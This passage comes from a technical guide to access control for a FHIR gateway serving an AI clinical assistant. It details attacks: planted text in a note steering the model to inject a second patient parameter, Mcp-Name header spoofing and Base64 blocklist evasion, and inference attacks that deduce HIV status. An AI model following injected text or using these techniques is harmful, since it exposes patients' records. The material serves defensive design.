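| Confine to one patient | Yes | Several patient identifiers in one query (version 0.3.0) |
| Query templates | Yes | A check on the HTTP method (0.2.0) |
| Rewrite the query | No | Plugins can change a request (0.2.0) and remove its parameters (0.4.0) |
| Filter the response | A hook where plugins can run their own code | |

The sample list plugin lets any client create a patient, then uses the hook to add the new patient to the list of those the user may access.

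### Whose record a resource belongs to

Confining a query to one patient sounds exact, but compartments overlap. Suppose patient 456 tells the hospital that her son, patient 123, has asthma, and the hospital records her as the person who asserted it. HL7's table places a Condition in the compartment of the patient it describes and also in that of a patient who asserted it. On a server that follows the table, two similar searches return different results:

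```
GET [base]/Condition?patient=456      her own conditions
GET [base]/Patient/456/Condition      her own conditions and her son's asthma
```

In *Compartment search behaviour*, a discussion among FHIR implementers, McKenzie and Villadsen (2020) treat these two forms as equivalent, and a gateway developer could easily do the same. With the second form, an assistant that summarises the mother's record might list asthma among her diagnoses. The gateway should therefore require the `patient` parameter, which selects only records about that patient.

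HL7's *Resource CompartmentDefinition* warns that compartments may not be sufficient for access control. A client can use the `_include` parameter to request resources that the results refer to, which may lie outside the compartment. The Binary resource, which can hold a scanned letter, is also outside the compartment, although HL7 names it as relevant to access control. HL7 adds that servers typically do not support the full definition of a compartment and have no standard way to describe how theirs differs. A gateway that relies on the published table may therefore enforce a different boundary from the one the server uses.

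### "GET /Patient" under each method

`GET [base]/Patient` requests every patient on the server because it has no search parameters. Suppose Dr Osei's assistant sends it at a hospital with 200,000 patients, 40 of them hers. Her token has the scope `user/Patient.rs`, which is not limited to one patient and might not narrow the search by itself. Firely's *Access control and SMART on FHIR*, the documentation of another FHIR server, says that requests with a user-level scope return all matching resources, and strongly advises adding further checks.

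If the gateway confines queries to one patient, it refuses this query because it names no patient. The sample list plugin grants access if all the patients in a query are on the user's list, and a query that refers to nobody logically meets that condition, so the rule must also require at least one patient. With this method, Dr Osei cannot use the assistant to find out who her patients are, because she needs an identifier before she can ask anything.

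With templates, the gateway refuses the bare query as well, but a developer could permit this one:

```
GET [base]/Patient?general-practitioner=Practitioner/osei
```

The gateway must still check that the practitioner named in the query is the user identified in the token. The hospital has to write and maintain a template for every legitimate question that spans patients, and the assistant has to send each question in the permitted form.

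With rewriting, the assistant can send `GET [base]/Patient` and the gateway adds the `general-practitioner` condition. Dr Osei gets her 40 patients, but neither she nor the model receives notice that the gateway narrowed the search. If she asks how many patients at the hospital have diabetes, the model may count those among her 40 and present the result as the hospital's total. Rewriting also works only if the access rule can be expressed as a search parameter. A doctor covering a colleague's patients overnight is not their general practitioner in the record, so this rewrite would leave those patients out of the doctor's results.

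Rewriting can also fail because FHIR advises servers to ignore search parameters they do not support. A server without support for `general-practitioner` could drop the added condition and return all 200,000 patients. The gateway can request strict handling, under which the server should report an error instead. It can also check the link in the response that shows which search the server actually ran.

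Developers also have to find every place where a search can occur. The *Search Narrowing Interceptor* in HAPI FHIR, an open-source FHIR server, rewrites searches to cover only the resources or compartments the user may access. A FHIR update can also contain a search, when it identifies the resource to change by a condition instead of a known identifier. A later release of HAPI FHIR added an option to narrow those conditions too.

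Filtering the response gives Dr Osei the same 40 patients but takes much more work. The server must produce 200,000 records, and the gateway must parse them all and keep only one in 5,000. If results arrive in pages of 50, the gateway reads 100 pages on average to find one of her patients. It also holds every other patient's data while it filters, so a bug in the filter can expose records that the other three methods would never have fetched.

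| Method | What the gateway does | What the assistant receives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confine to one patient | Refuses | An error | Cannot produce a list of patients |
| Query templates | Refuses unless the query has a permitted form | An error, or 40 patients | A template for each kind of question |
| Rewrite the query | Adds a condition | 40 patients | The model does not know that the list is partial |
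| Filter the response | Fetches everything and discards most of it | 40 patients | Heavy load, and unneeded data in the gateway |

The first method, plus a few templates for data not tied to any patient, is usually enough for an assistant that works on one chart at a time. The other two are more useful where users have legitimate questions about groups of patients.

### Requests that do not name their patient

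Confinement depends on finding a patient in the request. A read by resource identifier does not contain one:

```
GET [base]/Observation/obs-77
```

The gateway cannot tell from this request which patient the Observation belongs to. Google suggests fetching the resource first and then checking whether the user may access the patient it refers to. This is safe for a read because the gateway can withhold the result. For an update or a deletion, the gateway has to look up the resource before it forwards the request, because the record would already have changed by the time it could check the response.

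A hospital can avoid the extra step by refusing reads by identifier and having its tools send a search instead:

```
GET [base]/Observation?_id=obs-77&patient=123
```

The server returns the Observation only if both conditions match, and the gateway can check the patient before forwarding anything. This approach does not work for a scanned letter in a Binary resource, which has no patient parameter. The gateway would have to find the document record that points to the letter and check the patient in that record.

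Page links are harder. When a search has many results, the server returns the first page with a link to the next. On a HAPI FHIR server the link looks roughly like this, with the identifier shortened:

```
GET [base]?_getpages=4fa95271-bb38
```

The identifier in the link points to a stored set of results, and the link does not identify the patient or the original search. The gateway's stateless core keeps no record of which links belong to which search, so a template allows all links of this kind. Google acknowledges a security risk but judges it "probably ok" because the identifiers are random and short-lived.

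That is reasonable protection against guessing, but a language model can already have a valid link in its conversation. Suppose the assistant fetches the first page of patient 123's Observations, and then Dr Osei moves to patient 456's chart and gets a new token. If the model has a tool that follows page links and calls it with the old link, the gateway lets the request through, and patient 123's results arrive under a token for patient 456.

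The gateway could check the patient in every resource on the page, but it would have to parse them all. Alternatively, it could replace each page link in a response with its own signed link containing the patient's identifier. When the link comes back, the gateway would verify the signature and compare the patient with the one in the token, which would keep the core stateless.

### One request for a whole record

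`GET [base]/Patient/123/$everything` specifies a patient, so it passes the patient check. The dollar sign marks an operation, a FHIR request that runs a defined procedure on the server. HL7's *Operation-patient-everything* recommends that the server return at least every resource it has in the patient's compartment and anything those resources refer to, including attachments. The server returns all of this in one bundle unless the client requests pages.

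HL7 intends the `$everything` operation for patients who want their full record and for bulk downloads by providers. Google also considers it useful for health workers' apps, which can fetch all updates for a patient in one query. It returns far more than an assistant needs if the assistant is looking for eight HbA1c results. A token with the scope `patient/Observation.rs` should not permit the operation, because the result contains other resource types. The gateway can refuse the operation or add `_type=Observation` to limit the resource types returned.

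`GET [base]/Patient/$everything` has no patient identifier. If the user's authorization is not tied to one patient, HL7 defines the request as covering all the patients the user can access, which may be everyone in the record system. The server may return an error instead, but a gateway should not rely on that.

Even when a request identifies one patient, the Patient-everything operation can also return data from other patient records. Microsoft's *Patient-everything in FHIR*, which documents an older service, describes a server that follows "see also" links from one Patient resource to another and returns everything for those patients too. Such links normally connect two records of the same person. But if a clerk linked the wrong records, a request for patient 123 would also return a stranger's chart, and the gateway couldn't detect this from the address. An allowlist should therefore name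 each permitted operation instead of allowing any address that begins with `Patient/123`.

### Many requests in one body

A FHIR batch packs several requests into one. The client posts a Bundle resource to the server's base address, and each entry in the bundle has its own method and address:

```json
{
  "resourceType": "Bundle",
  "type": "batch",
  "entry": [
    { "request": { "method": "GET",
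        "url": "Observation?patient=123&code=4548-4" } },
    { "request": { "method": "GET",
        "url": "Observation?patient=456&code=4548-4" } },
    { "request": { "method": "DELETE",
        "url": "MedicationRequest/rx-88" } }
  ]
}
```

The outer request is `POST [base]`, which names no resource type or patient. A gateway that checks only the outer request has to allow or refuse all three entries together, without reading them. If it reads the body and the token is for patient 123's Observations, it can allow the first entry, refuse the second because it is for a different patient, and refuse the third because it is outside the token's scope.

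Health Samurai's *Batch/Transaction* describes this kind of check in Aidbox, the company's FHIR server. Aidbox authorizes the bundle, then each entry as if it had arrived alone. In a batch, the server processes the permitted entries and returns a 403 error for each one it denies. In a transaction, the entries must succeed or fail together, so one denied entry cancels them all. Oracle's *Run a FHIR batch (or FHIR transaction) bundle* describes a narrower approach, listing the operations that a batch may contain and the scope each one needs.

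A gateway can do the same work, but transactions complicate it. An entry may use a temporary identifier to refer to a resource that another entry in the same bundle will create. If a transaction creates a patient and an Observation for that patient, the Observation has no real patient identifier when the gateway inspects it. The gateway has to match the temporary identifier to the new Patient entry before it can apply any patient rule.

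For most assistants, it would be simpler for the gateway to refuse bundles. Batches save network trips, but the time saved is small compared with the time a model takes to write each call. A hospital that needs transactions, for example to save an order and its supporting records together, can permit them only for the client that needs them.

### When the gateway and the server read a request differently

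Every check so far depends on the gateway and the server interpreting a request in the same way. If they do not, the server carries out a different request from the one the gateway approved.

Suppose the MCP server builds its FHIR searches by joining pieces of text, and planted text in a note leads the model to write this `code` argument:

```json
{
  "patient": "123",
  "code": "4548-4&patient=456"
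}
```

The tool call names patient 123, and its code is a piece of text, as the tool's definition requires. But an ampersand separates parameters in a web address, so the joined search has two patients:

```
GET [base]/Observation?patient=123&code=4548-4&patient=456
```

A query can repeat a parameter, as in `Observation?patient=123&patient=456`. FHIR treats the two values as conditions that must both hold, so a correct server would look for Observations that are about both patients and find none. But if the gateway checks only the first `patient` and the server uses only the last, the gateway approves a search for patient 123 and the server returns patient 456's results.

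The MCP server should prevent this by encoding the ampersand as `%26`, which makes the whole string a single, meaningless test code. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but the gateway should not rely on them to do so. It can refuse any query in which `patient` occurs more than once. It can also build a new query from the values it has checked and forward that instead of the original.

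Bundles allow a more damaging mismatch. Aidbox also accepts a bundle of type `collection`, which is meant to hold resources without any requests, and saves every resource in it. FHIR's rules forbid `request` fields in such a bundle. According to Health Samurai, Aidbox rejects a bundle that breaks this rule under two of its validation settings, but ignores the `request` fields under a third, called legacy mode. An attacker could then send this:

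```json
{
  "resourceType": "Bundle",
  "type": "collection",
  "entry": [
    {
      "request": { "method": "GET", "url": "Patient/123" },
      "resource": { "resourceType": "Patient", "id": "123",
                    "birthDate": "1990-01-01" }
    }
  ]
}
```

A gateway that checks the `request` field finds a harmless read, but Aidbox in legacy mode ignores that field and treats the entry as a write that replaces patient 123's details with a birth date. Aidbox applies its access rules to each entry, so it blocks the write if the gateway forwards the user's read-only token but allows it if the gateway uses its own, more powerful credential.

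Using the same parser on both sides reduces this risk. Google's *FHIR Info Gateway* explains that the Info Gateway is a small FHIR server and uses HAPI FHIR's library. It should therefore interpret most requests the same way as a HAPI FHIR server behind it. This is less certain with other servers.

### Method and tool names in MCP headers

The same problem occurs one hop earlier, between the MCP client and the MCP server. Before July 2026, a gateway could block a specific tool only by parsing every request body to find the tool's name. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, reports that many firewalls could not do this, so in most cases he had seen, nobody wrote rules to block specific tools.

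The July revision requires clients to copy the method into a header called `Mcp-Method` and, for tool calls, the tool's name into `Mcp-Name`. A gateway that matches on these still has to decrypt the connection, because the headers travel inside the same encryption as the body. The cost is that every request now contains the tool's name twice, and the two copies can differ:

```
POST /mcp
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
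Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_labs

{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "export_all", "arguments": {} }
}
```

If a request names `search_labs` in its header but `export_all` in its body, the gateway reads the header and allows the request, and a server that reads only the body runs `export_all`. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the header and reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020. It also allows only one message in each request body, so a client cannot hide a second tool call behind the first, as it could hide a second request in a FHIR batch.

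Servers that follow older versions of the protocol don't have to check that these headers match the request body. A client could declare the November 2025 version and add a false `Mcp-Name` header, and the server could still act on the body. Model Context Protocol therefore advises gateways that enforce policy on these headers to check the declared version and reject requests that declare an older version or none. This will turn away some legitimate clients, because official client software can fall back to the older protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. Körbächer suggests sending older traffic to a gateway that inspects bodies instead.

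The version check has to cover every route. Körbächer's sample configuration sends requests with a European region header to one server and applies the check there. Requests without that header go to a default server with no check. He presents the check as an illustration, and a hospital that copies it should add it to both routes.

Encoding can also defeat a header rule. A tool's name may contain characters that HTTP headers do not allow, in which case the client writes it in Base64, a way of spelling any data in plain letters and digits. Suppose a gateway blocks `export_all` by comparing text, and a client sends this:

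```
Mcp-Name: =?base64?ZXhwb3J0X2FsbA==?=
```

This decodes to `export_all`. The server, which has to decode the value before comparing it with the body, finds that they match and runs the tool. The blocklist missed it because the gateway compared the encoded text. An allowlist containing only `search_labs` would have refused the request even without decoding the value.

Model Context Protocol's guidance is unclear on how far a gateway may rely on the headers. The release announcement says that gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". But SEP-2243, the proposal that introduced the headers, forbids gateways and servers from treating the copied values as trusted input for security decisions. It explains that the values come from tool call arguments, which a language model or a malicious client may have influenced. This wording is in the accepted proposal but not in the final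 transport rules.

A match between the header and the body shows that both contain the same value, but not that the user has a right to access what it identifies. If a server had the client copy the patient argument into a header, a misled model could write 456 and the header and body would still match. The proposal requires a separate check of the user's permissions before a header value leads to any access.

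Refusing a request based on its headers is much safer than granting one on that basis. *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways*, by the networking vendor Tigera, recommends using headers to reject tools that no policy could allow, while treating the body as authoritative. A hospital needs to check the body or the later FHIR request anyway, because patient identifiers should stay out of the headers.

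### What a strict allowlist guarantees

A strict allowlist for the HbA1c assistant could consist of one rule in front of the FHIR server:

```
GET [base]/Observation
  patient   required, exactly once, same as the token's patient
  code      required, exactly once, must be 4548-4
  date      optional, at most twice
  any other parameter, method, address or body: refuse
```

Any request the gateway forwards under this rule is a search and cannot change the record. It asks for one kind of test, only for the patient in the token, and contains no operation, bundle, page link or `_include`. An attacker who controls every word the model writes can therefore obtain only patient 123's HbA1c results through this connection.

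These properties belong to the request. For the response to be equally narrow, several other things have to be true:

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The gateway and the server interpret the request in the same way | The server searches for a different patient |
| The server applies every parameter | It ignores `code` and returns all of the patient's Observations |
| The token identifies the right patient | The clinician receives results from the chart she had open earlier |
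| The hospital filed each result under the right patient | Another person's result appears in the list |
| Every request passes through the gateway | The rule has no effect on requests that take another route |

A hospital can test the first two by sending requests that ought to fail. It could send the gateway a search with two `patient` parameters, a batch with one forbidden entry and a search with an invented parameter. It could also send the FHIR server a search with an unsupported parameter, to see whether the server reports an error or ignores the condition. A call with mismatched names will show whether the MCP server returns error -32020. The hospital should repeat these tests after every upgrade, because a new version can change how the gateway or the server parses a request. HAPI FHIR's developers give similar advice about its *Authorization Interceptor*, which enforces allow and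 block rules inside the FHIR server. They say they have tested it well but cannot predict every environment, and they urge users to "do lots of testing".

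## What permitted queries can reveal indirectly

The HbA1c rule is safe partly because the client can choose only the patient and the dates. Most gateways have to allow more choice, and a client that chooses its own search conditions can learn protected facts from answers that do not contain them, which is called inference.

Suppose a hospital lets a community health worker read patient 123's record, except for the HIV test results. The gateway refuses every direct search for those results and removes them from every response. The worker can still learn that the patient has HIV if the gateway allows searches that select patients by their test results.

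### Conditions on another resource

Chaining is a FHIR feature that selects resources by the properties of other resources they refer to. HL7 (2023) defines reverse chaining as the opposite: it selects resources by the properties of resources that refer to them. Since an Observation refers to its patient, the first search below is chained and the second is reverse chained:

```
GET [base]/Observation?subject:Patient.family=Chalmers
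GET [base]/Patient?_has:Observation:patient:code-value-quantity=http://loinc.org|4548-4$gt9
```

The first returns the Observations of everyone called Chalmers. The second returns every patient who has had an HbA1c result above 9%.

SMART scopes do not settle who may run chained searches, which filter one type of resource by conditions on another. In *Scoped and chained parameters*, Millar (2018) asked other developers whether a server should allow a search for Observations by patient surname when the token covers only Observations. He thought the server should refuse, because the client would learn the patients' surname from the results. Josh Mandel, one of SMART's designers, replied that SMART does not try to define authorization in that much detail. Each hospital therefore has to decide whether permission to read one type of resource includes permission to filter it by another.

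### The viral load search

Google works through a reverse-chained search in its gateway design. With patient 123 filled in, it looks like this:

```
GET [base]/Patient?_id=123&_has:Observation:patient:code-value-quantity=http://loinc.org|59419-2$gt1000||
```

The `_id` parameter selects one patient, and the `_has` parameter requires at least one Observation about her to have the code for HIV viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) and a value above 1,000. The dollar sign joins the code and the value, so both must apply to the same Observation.

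If patient 123 has ever had such a result, the server returns her ordinary Patient resource, with her name and birth date. Otherwise it returns an empty bundle. The health worker already knew those details, but now also knows she has HIV. An empty bundle reveals less, because it could mean that she does not have HIV, that her results have all been low, or that nobody has tested her.

The search passes a check that confines each query to one patient, because it specifies only patient 123. Filtering the response does not help either, because the filter removes viral load Observations, and the response contains either a Patient resource that the worker is allowed to see or nothing.

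Rewriting is harder than it looks. The `code:not` condition that removes viral loads from an Observation search does not work here, because a Patient resource has no test code. The gateway would have to add the exclusion as a second `_has`:

```
&_has:Observation:patient:code:not=http://loinc.org|59419-2
```

But a server evaluates each `_has` parameter independently, as Winterop notes in its FHIR software documentation. The rewritten search would select patient 123 if she has a high viral load and any other Observation, such as a blood pressure reading. Almost every patient has one, so the result would not change. The gateway cannot put the exclusion inside the original condition, because HL7 does not allow modifiers such as `:not` on parameters that join two values.

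Deleting the `_has` condition would be worse. The server would return patient 123 every time, and a model not informed of the change would report that she has a high viral load. A safe rewrite must account for the meaning of the whole query, and Google says it disabled chaining in the gateway's first release because this is difficult.

Disabling chaining does not protect a fact that also appears elsewhere in the record. Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues point out that a system can withhold all its sensitive data and still leak it through dependencies between that data and the rest. A prescription for antiretroviral drugs usually means that the patient has HIV, although some people take these drugs to prevent infection. A hospital that hides viral loads but shows the medication list therefore usually still reveals the diagnosis. Hiding the drugs as well could lead a clinician to prescribe something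 that interacts with them.

### From yes or no to a number

The viral load search gives a yes or no, but the client chooses the threshold and can repeat the search with a different one. Suppose patient 123's highest recorded viral load is 87,400 copies per millilitre, and the health worker knows only that it lies between 0 and 1,024,000. Each search tests the middle of the remaining range:

| Search | Threshold | Patient returned? | Remaining range |
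|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512,000 | No | 0 to 512,000 |
| 2 | 256,000 | No | 0 to 256,000 |
| 3 | 128,000 | No | 0 to 128,000 |
| 4 | 64,000 | Yes | 64,000 to 128,000 |
| 5 | 96,000 | No | 64,000 to 96,000 |
| 6 | 80,000 | Yes | 80,000 to 96,000 |
| 7 | 88,000 | No | 80,000 to 88,000 |
| 8 | 84,000 | Yes | 84,000 to 88,000 |
| 9 | 86,000 | Yes | 86,000 to 88,000 |
| 10 | 87,000 | Yes | 87,000 to 88,000 |

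Each answer halves the possible range, so 10 answers narrow the value to one of 1,024 (2^10) intervals, each 1,000 copies wide. Ten more searches would narrow it to about one copy. One instruction to an assistant can produce dozens of requests, so the number alone would not make ten searches about one patient look unusual.

### Errors that confirm a record exists

Sometimes the mere fact that a record exists is sensitive. If an addiction clinic runs its own FHIR server, anyone with a Patient resource there has probably been treated for addiction.

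HL7 describes several ways for a server to respond when a user isn't allowed to see the requested data. An empty bundle looks the same as the result of a search that found nothing. A 404 error ("Not Found") also hides whether the record exists, although it confirms that the user's login worked. A 403 error ("Forbidden") reveals that the user lacks permission. If the server returns 403 for records that exist and 404 for records that do not, a client can find out who is a patient by trying identifiers.

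An implementer on HL7's issue tracker objected to guidance that seemed to recommend a 401 error for unauthorized requests, for the same reason. The user could search for another patient's HIV test and learn from the error that a result exists. Returning the same error in both cases removes this signal, but other signals are easier to overlook:

- A client can search for Observations by a patient's medical record number. If no patient has that number, HL7 allows the server to return an empty bundle with a warning that says so. An empty bundle without the warning then suggests that the patient exists.
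- Some servers let a client create a resource at an address of its own choosing. If the client tries this at an address that already holds a hidden record, the server cannot plausibly answer "Not Found". HL7 calls this a minor but potentially significant leak.

### Two counts that differ by one person

A hospital might give a planning assistant access to counts but not to records. FHIR supports this with `_summary=count`, which returns only the number of matches. Suppose the assistant sends these two searches, with [HIV] standing for the diagnosis code:

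```
GET [base]/Patient?general-practitioner=Practitioner/osei
    &_has:Condition:patient:code=[HIV]&_summary=count              → 41

GET [base]/Patient?general-practitioner=Practitioner/osei
    &_has:Condition:patient:code=[HIV]&birthdate=ne1957-03-02
    &_summary=count                                                → 40
```

The letters "ne" mean "not equal". If patient 123 is Dr Osei's only patient born on 2 March 1957, the drop from 41 to 40 shows that the patient has an HIV diagnosis. If both counts had been 41, she would have none on record. Neither count is suspicious alone. Comparing them in this way is called differencing.

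A client can use differencing without chaining queries. For example, it could count the HIV diagnoses recorded up to Monday and then those recorded up to Tuesday. Anyone who sees both counts and knows that only one patient visited on Tuesday can infer from any increase that this patient was newly diagnosed.

Refusing counts for small groups does not stop a client from singling out a patient. With a minimum of 10, counts of 41 and 40 are both allowed, and their difference can isolate one person. Denning, Denning and Schwartz proved in *The Tracker* (1979) that minimum sizes fail much more generally. They studied databases of *n* records that refuse any query covering fewer than *k* records or more than *n* − *k*. The upper limit is necessary because a client could otherwise subtract a very large group's count from the total to get the count for a small group.

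A tracker is a search condition that lets a client calculate an answer the database refuses to give. Let C be the small group of interest and T a much larger group. The client can calculate the size of C from permitted queries:

```
count(C) = count(C or T) + count(C or not T) − n
```

Every record is either in T or not in T, so the two counts together include each record in C twice and every other record once. Subtracting *n* leaves the size of C. The same formula works for sums.

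In their example, a college has 12 employees, and the database refuses groups smaller than 2 or larger than 10. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science, so a direct query about her salary fails. The questioner uses "male" as the tracker. Salaries for "Dodd or male" total $119,000, those for "Dodd or female" total $90,000, and the whole payroll is $194,000. Dodd therefore earns $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000.

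Any condition that covers between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* records can serve as a tracker for the whole database. At a hospital with 200,000 patients (*n*) and a minimum group of 10 (*k*), that range is 20 to 199,980 patients. Denning and colleagues proved that a tracker must exist if *n* is at least 4*k* and the records fall into at least 2*k* + 1 distinguishable classes. The hospital needs only 21 classes, which years of birth alone would supply. Denning and colleagues concluded that raising the minimum far enough to prevent this would ruin the statistics without securing the records.

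FHIR's basic search cannot join different parameters with "or", so a client may be unable to send the general formula directly. This restriction gives limited protection, because the 41 and 40 counts use only "and" and one exclusion. Denning and colleagues call that form an individual tracker. Using one requires some knowledge of the person, which a clinician's assistant usually has.

### Noise and reconstruction

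If exact counts are dangerous, the server or the gateway can add random noise, for example reporting 38 or 43 instead of 41. Dinur and Nissim showed in 2003 how much noise is needed. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains Dinur and Nissim's two main results for a dataset in which each person has one secret bit, such as whether they have HIV. The attacker knows enough about everyone to define groups, and receives a noisy count of the people in each group whose secret bit is 1.

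In the first result, an attacker with unlimited queries asks for a count of every possible group, then picks any assignment of bits that fits all the answers. If no count is wrong by more than a fraction α of the dataset, that assignment is correct for all but a fraction 4α of the people. With 100 patients and counts that are off by at most 5, the attacker gets at least 80 bits right.

If the attacker's guess were wrong about more than 20 patients, it would have more than 10 mistakes in one direction, for example patients who have HIV but whom the guess marks as HIV-negative. One of the queries counted exactly those patients. The true count is more than 10 and the guess implies 0. No single answer can be within 5 of both, so the answer to that query would have ruled out the guess.

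This attack needs 2^100 queries for 100 patients, which is impossible in practice. The second result is more worrying because the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of people. The attacker asks about random groups and uses linear programming, a standard method for solving large systems of constraints, to find bits that fit the answers. The attack recovers most of the dataset if the error in each count is well below √*n*. For 10,000 patients, √*n* is 100, so counts accurate to within five patients are far too accurate to protect the data if the client can ask tens of thousands of questions.

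Dwork and Nissim point out in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* (2004) that the noise needed to protect people makes the answers almost useless unless the total number of queries grows more slowly than the database. Modest noise can therefore protect people only if the number of queries is also limited.

*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes a reconstruction attack that researchers carried out on Diffix, a commercial system designed to answer statistical queries privately. The original attack required a complete list of the clients' identifiers. An outsider might not have one, but hospital staff can often get a list of patients. In simulations, the reconstruction's accuracy depended on the size of the dataset, the amount of noise and the number of queries. Cohen and colleagues add that a larger demonstration by the US Census Bureau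 in 2018 led the bureau to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. This method adds noise so that any one person's data has only a small, measurable effect on the published results.

*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) notes that this theory does not mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed, because many different databases may fit the same statistics. This is more reassuring for a few published tables than for a gateway that keeps answering queries chosen by the client, since each new answer can rule out more of the alternatives.

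The system should also give equivalent queries the same noise. If it draws fresh noise each time, the client can repeat a query and average the answers. If each answer has a typical error of 4, the average of 400 answers has a typical error of only 0.2, which is small enough to distinguish 41 from 40. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) notes that keeping noise consistent is difficult if the query language is flexible, because the system has to recognise that two differently worded queries are equivalent. In FHIR, for example, `patient=123` and `subject=Patient/123` can select the same Observations.

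### Auditing past queries

Query auditing means checking each new query against earlier ones before answering it. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton's *Secure Databases* (1979) examines how users can compromise a database through a series of questions, and how hard this is to prevent.

Denning and Schlorer describe a method by Chin and Özsoyoğlu called the audit expert. It keeps a table with one column per person, and each answered query adds a row with a 1 for everyone it covered. With four patients, a sum over all of them and a sum over the last three give these rows:

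```
1 1 1 1
0 1 1 1
```

Subtracting the second row from the first gives `1 0 0 0`, a row with a single 1. Answering both queries would reveal the first patient's exact value, so the audit expert refuses the second.

Each update takes time proportional to the square of the number of people. For 200,000 patients, that is roughly 40 billion steps per query. The method also misses some disclosures. If the hospital counts HIV diagnoses in a group of ten people and the answer is 10, everyone in the group has HIV, but the method doesn't detect this because the table contains no row with a single 1.

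A refusal can also leak information. Suppose an auditor refuses a count only when the true answer would show that someone has HIV. A query about patient 456 alone then returns 0 if she does not have it and a refusal if she does. To avoid this, an auditor has to decide without using the answer to the new query. The audit expert meets this requirement because its table depends only on which people each query covered.

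Two users can also split the queries, with one asking for the count of 41 and the other for the count of 40. An auditor that keeps a separate history for each user would miss the connection. Keeping one history for all users would let it catch this, but it would also refuse an innocent user's query because of what someone else asked earlier.

### What the defences cost

| Defence | What legitimate users lose | What can still leak | Needs past queries? |
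|---|---|---|---|
| Ban chaining and reverse chaining | Searches for patients by test result or diagnosis | Differences between ordinary counts | No |
| Minimum group size | Counts for small clinics and rare diseases | Anything a tracker can calculate | No |
| Added noise | Exact counts, especially for small groups | Most of the dataset, if the client can ask enough questions | No, if equivalent queries get the same noise |
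| Query auditing | Answers that earlier queries have made unsafe | Approximate values, and facts that colluding users combine | Yes |

An assistant that works on one chart at a time loses almost nothing if chaining is banned, because it can search the patient's Observations directly. A diabetes team would lose more, since it could no longer ask for everyone with an HbA1c above 9%. The hospital can permit that one search and refuse other chains. In *Syntax for documenting chaining capabilities* (2021), a developer working on Aidbox says that they often need to restrict which chains are allowed, for security and performance. A sensible rule is that users may test a condition only on data they could read directly. Under this rule, the health worker could not use viral load in any search.

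Adding noise to query results works for planning dashboards but not for treatment, because a clinician needs the actual HbA1c result. Noise also makes statistics about small groups the least accurate. Denning proposed in 1980 that databases calculate statistics from random samples of the matching records, and found that the relative error falls as the group grows. A hospital-wide diabetes rate would remain useful, but the rate on a ward with 12 patients might not.

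Another possible defence is to refuse queries about groups that overlap too much with earlier ones. Denning and Schlorer dismiss it because ordinary statistics overlap all the time. A report with a total for all patients and separate totals for men and women would break the rule. They favour combining simple limits on group size with noise, and using audit trails to detect users who try to get around them.

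A stateless gateway can refuse the viral load search based on the `_has` parameter alone, and withhold a count below 10 when the response arrives. But if someone received a count of 41 a minute earlier, the gateway cannot detect that a count of 40 is now dangerous. To detect that, it needs a shared history of queries and a way to work out which patients each query covered, because the search address does not list them.

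## Limiting how many records can be taken

Bulk extraction means taking the records of many patients, by one export or by many small requests. Limiting it requires much less record-keeping than detecting inference. A gateway can recognise an export from its first request, but small requests look like ordinary work individually, so the gateway has to keep a running count of them.

### One export for thousands of patients

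FHIR has a standard way to copy records in bulk. HL7's *Bulk Data Access IG*, now in version 3.0.0, defines three addresses for it:

```
[base]/Patient/$export        all patients
[base]/Group/[id]/$export     the members of one group
[base]/$export                everything on the server
```

Each record system defines its own groups, such as an insurer's members or everyone with a certain diagnosis.

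The export is asynchronous: the server accepts the request, prepares files in the background and lets the client collect them later. Suppose a quality team wants the HbA1c results of 6,000 patients in a diabetes group:

```
GET [base]/Group/diabetes/$export?_type=Observation
    &_typeFilter=Observation%3Fcode%3D4548-4
Prefer: respond-async
→ 202 Accepted
  Content-Location: [base]/export-status/77

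GET [base]/export-status/77
→ 202 Accepted
  X-Progress: 50% complete
  Retry-After: 120

GET [base]/export-status/77
→ 200 OK, with a manifest

GET https://files.hospital.example/observations_1.ndjson
→ the results, one resource per line
```

The first request, the kick-off, starts the job and returns an address where the client can check progress. When the job finishes, that address returns a manifest listing the files and their download addresses. With eight results for each of the 6,000 patients, these four requests deliver 48,000 Observations. If the server ignores the optional `_typeFilter` condition, they deliver every Observation for those patients.

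The gateway should stop an unwanted export at the kick-off request, because the file downloads may bypass the gateway. HL7 allows the files to be stored on a separate file server. If the manifest's `requiresAccessToken` field is false, the download links can work without any credential until they expire. If such a manifest reached a language model, any tool that fetches web addresses could download the files.

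For exports, HL7 recommends SMART Backend Services, which lets programs obtain tokens without a user. In the process described by an earlier HL7 draft, *SMART Backend Services Authorization*, the hospital registers the client and its public key in advance and decides what it may access. The client then signs a one-time JWT with its private key and exchanges it for an access token with `system/` scopes. The access token should last no more than five minutes. According to the draft, this process is for situations with no compelling need for a user to authorize access at the time. An assistant that answers a signed-in clinician is a different situation, and its token should not permit exports.

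A gateway can refuse every export on the assistant's route. Clinicians lose nothing they need at the bedside, since HL7 says the export is not meant for real-time data exchange. The quality team can still run its export through a separately registered client on another route.

An allowlist refuses exports unless the hospital adds them to it. A hospital that uses a blocklist has to block exports under every HTTP method, because version 3.0.0 requires servers to support GET and also lets them support POST. In the draft of version 4.0.0, HL7 removes GET for kick-off requests and requires POST, so a rule that blocked only GET would stop working after an upgrade. The gateway should also decode the address before applying the rule, since `%24export` means the same as `$export`.

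The limits in HL7's specification protect the server's capacity but don't restrict how many patients an export covers. A server may answer a second export request with status 429 ("Too Many Requests") while the first export is still running, and should do the same if a client checks progress too often.

### The token bucket

With exports blocked, a client can still collect records through ordinary reads and searches. A rate limiter restricts how fast the client can send these requests, often using the token bucket algorithm. The tokens in this algorithm are counters, unrelated to access tokens.

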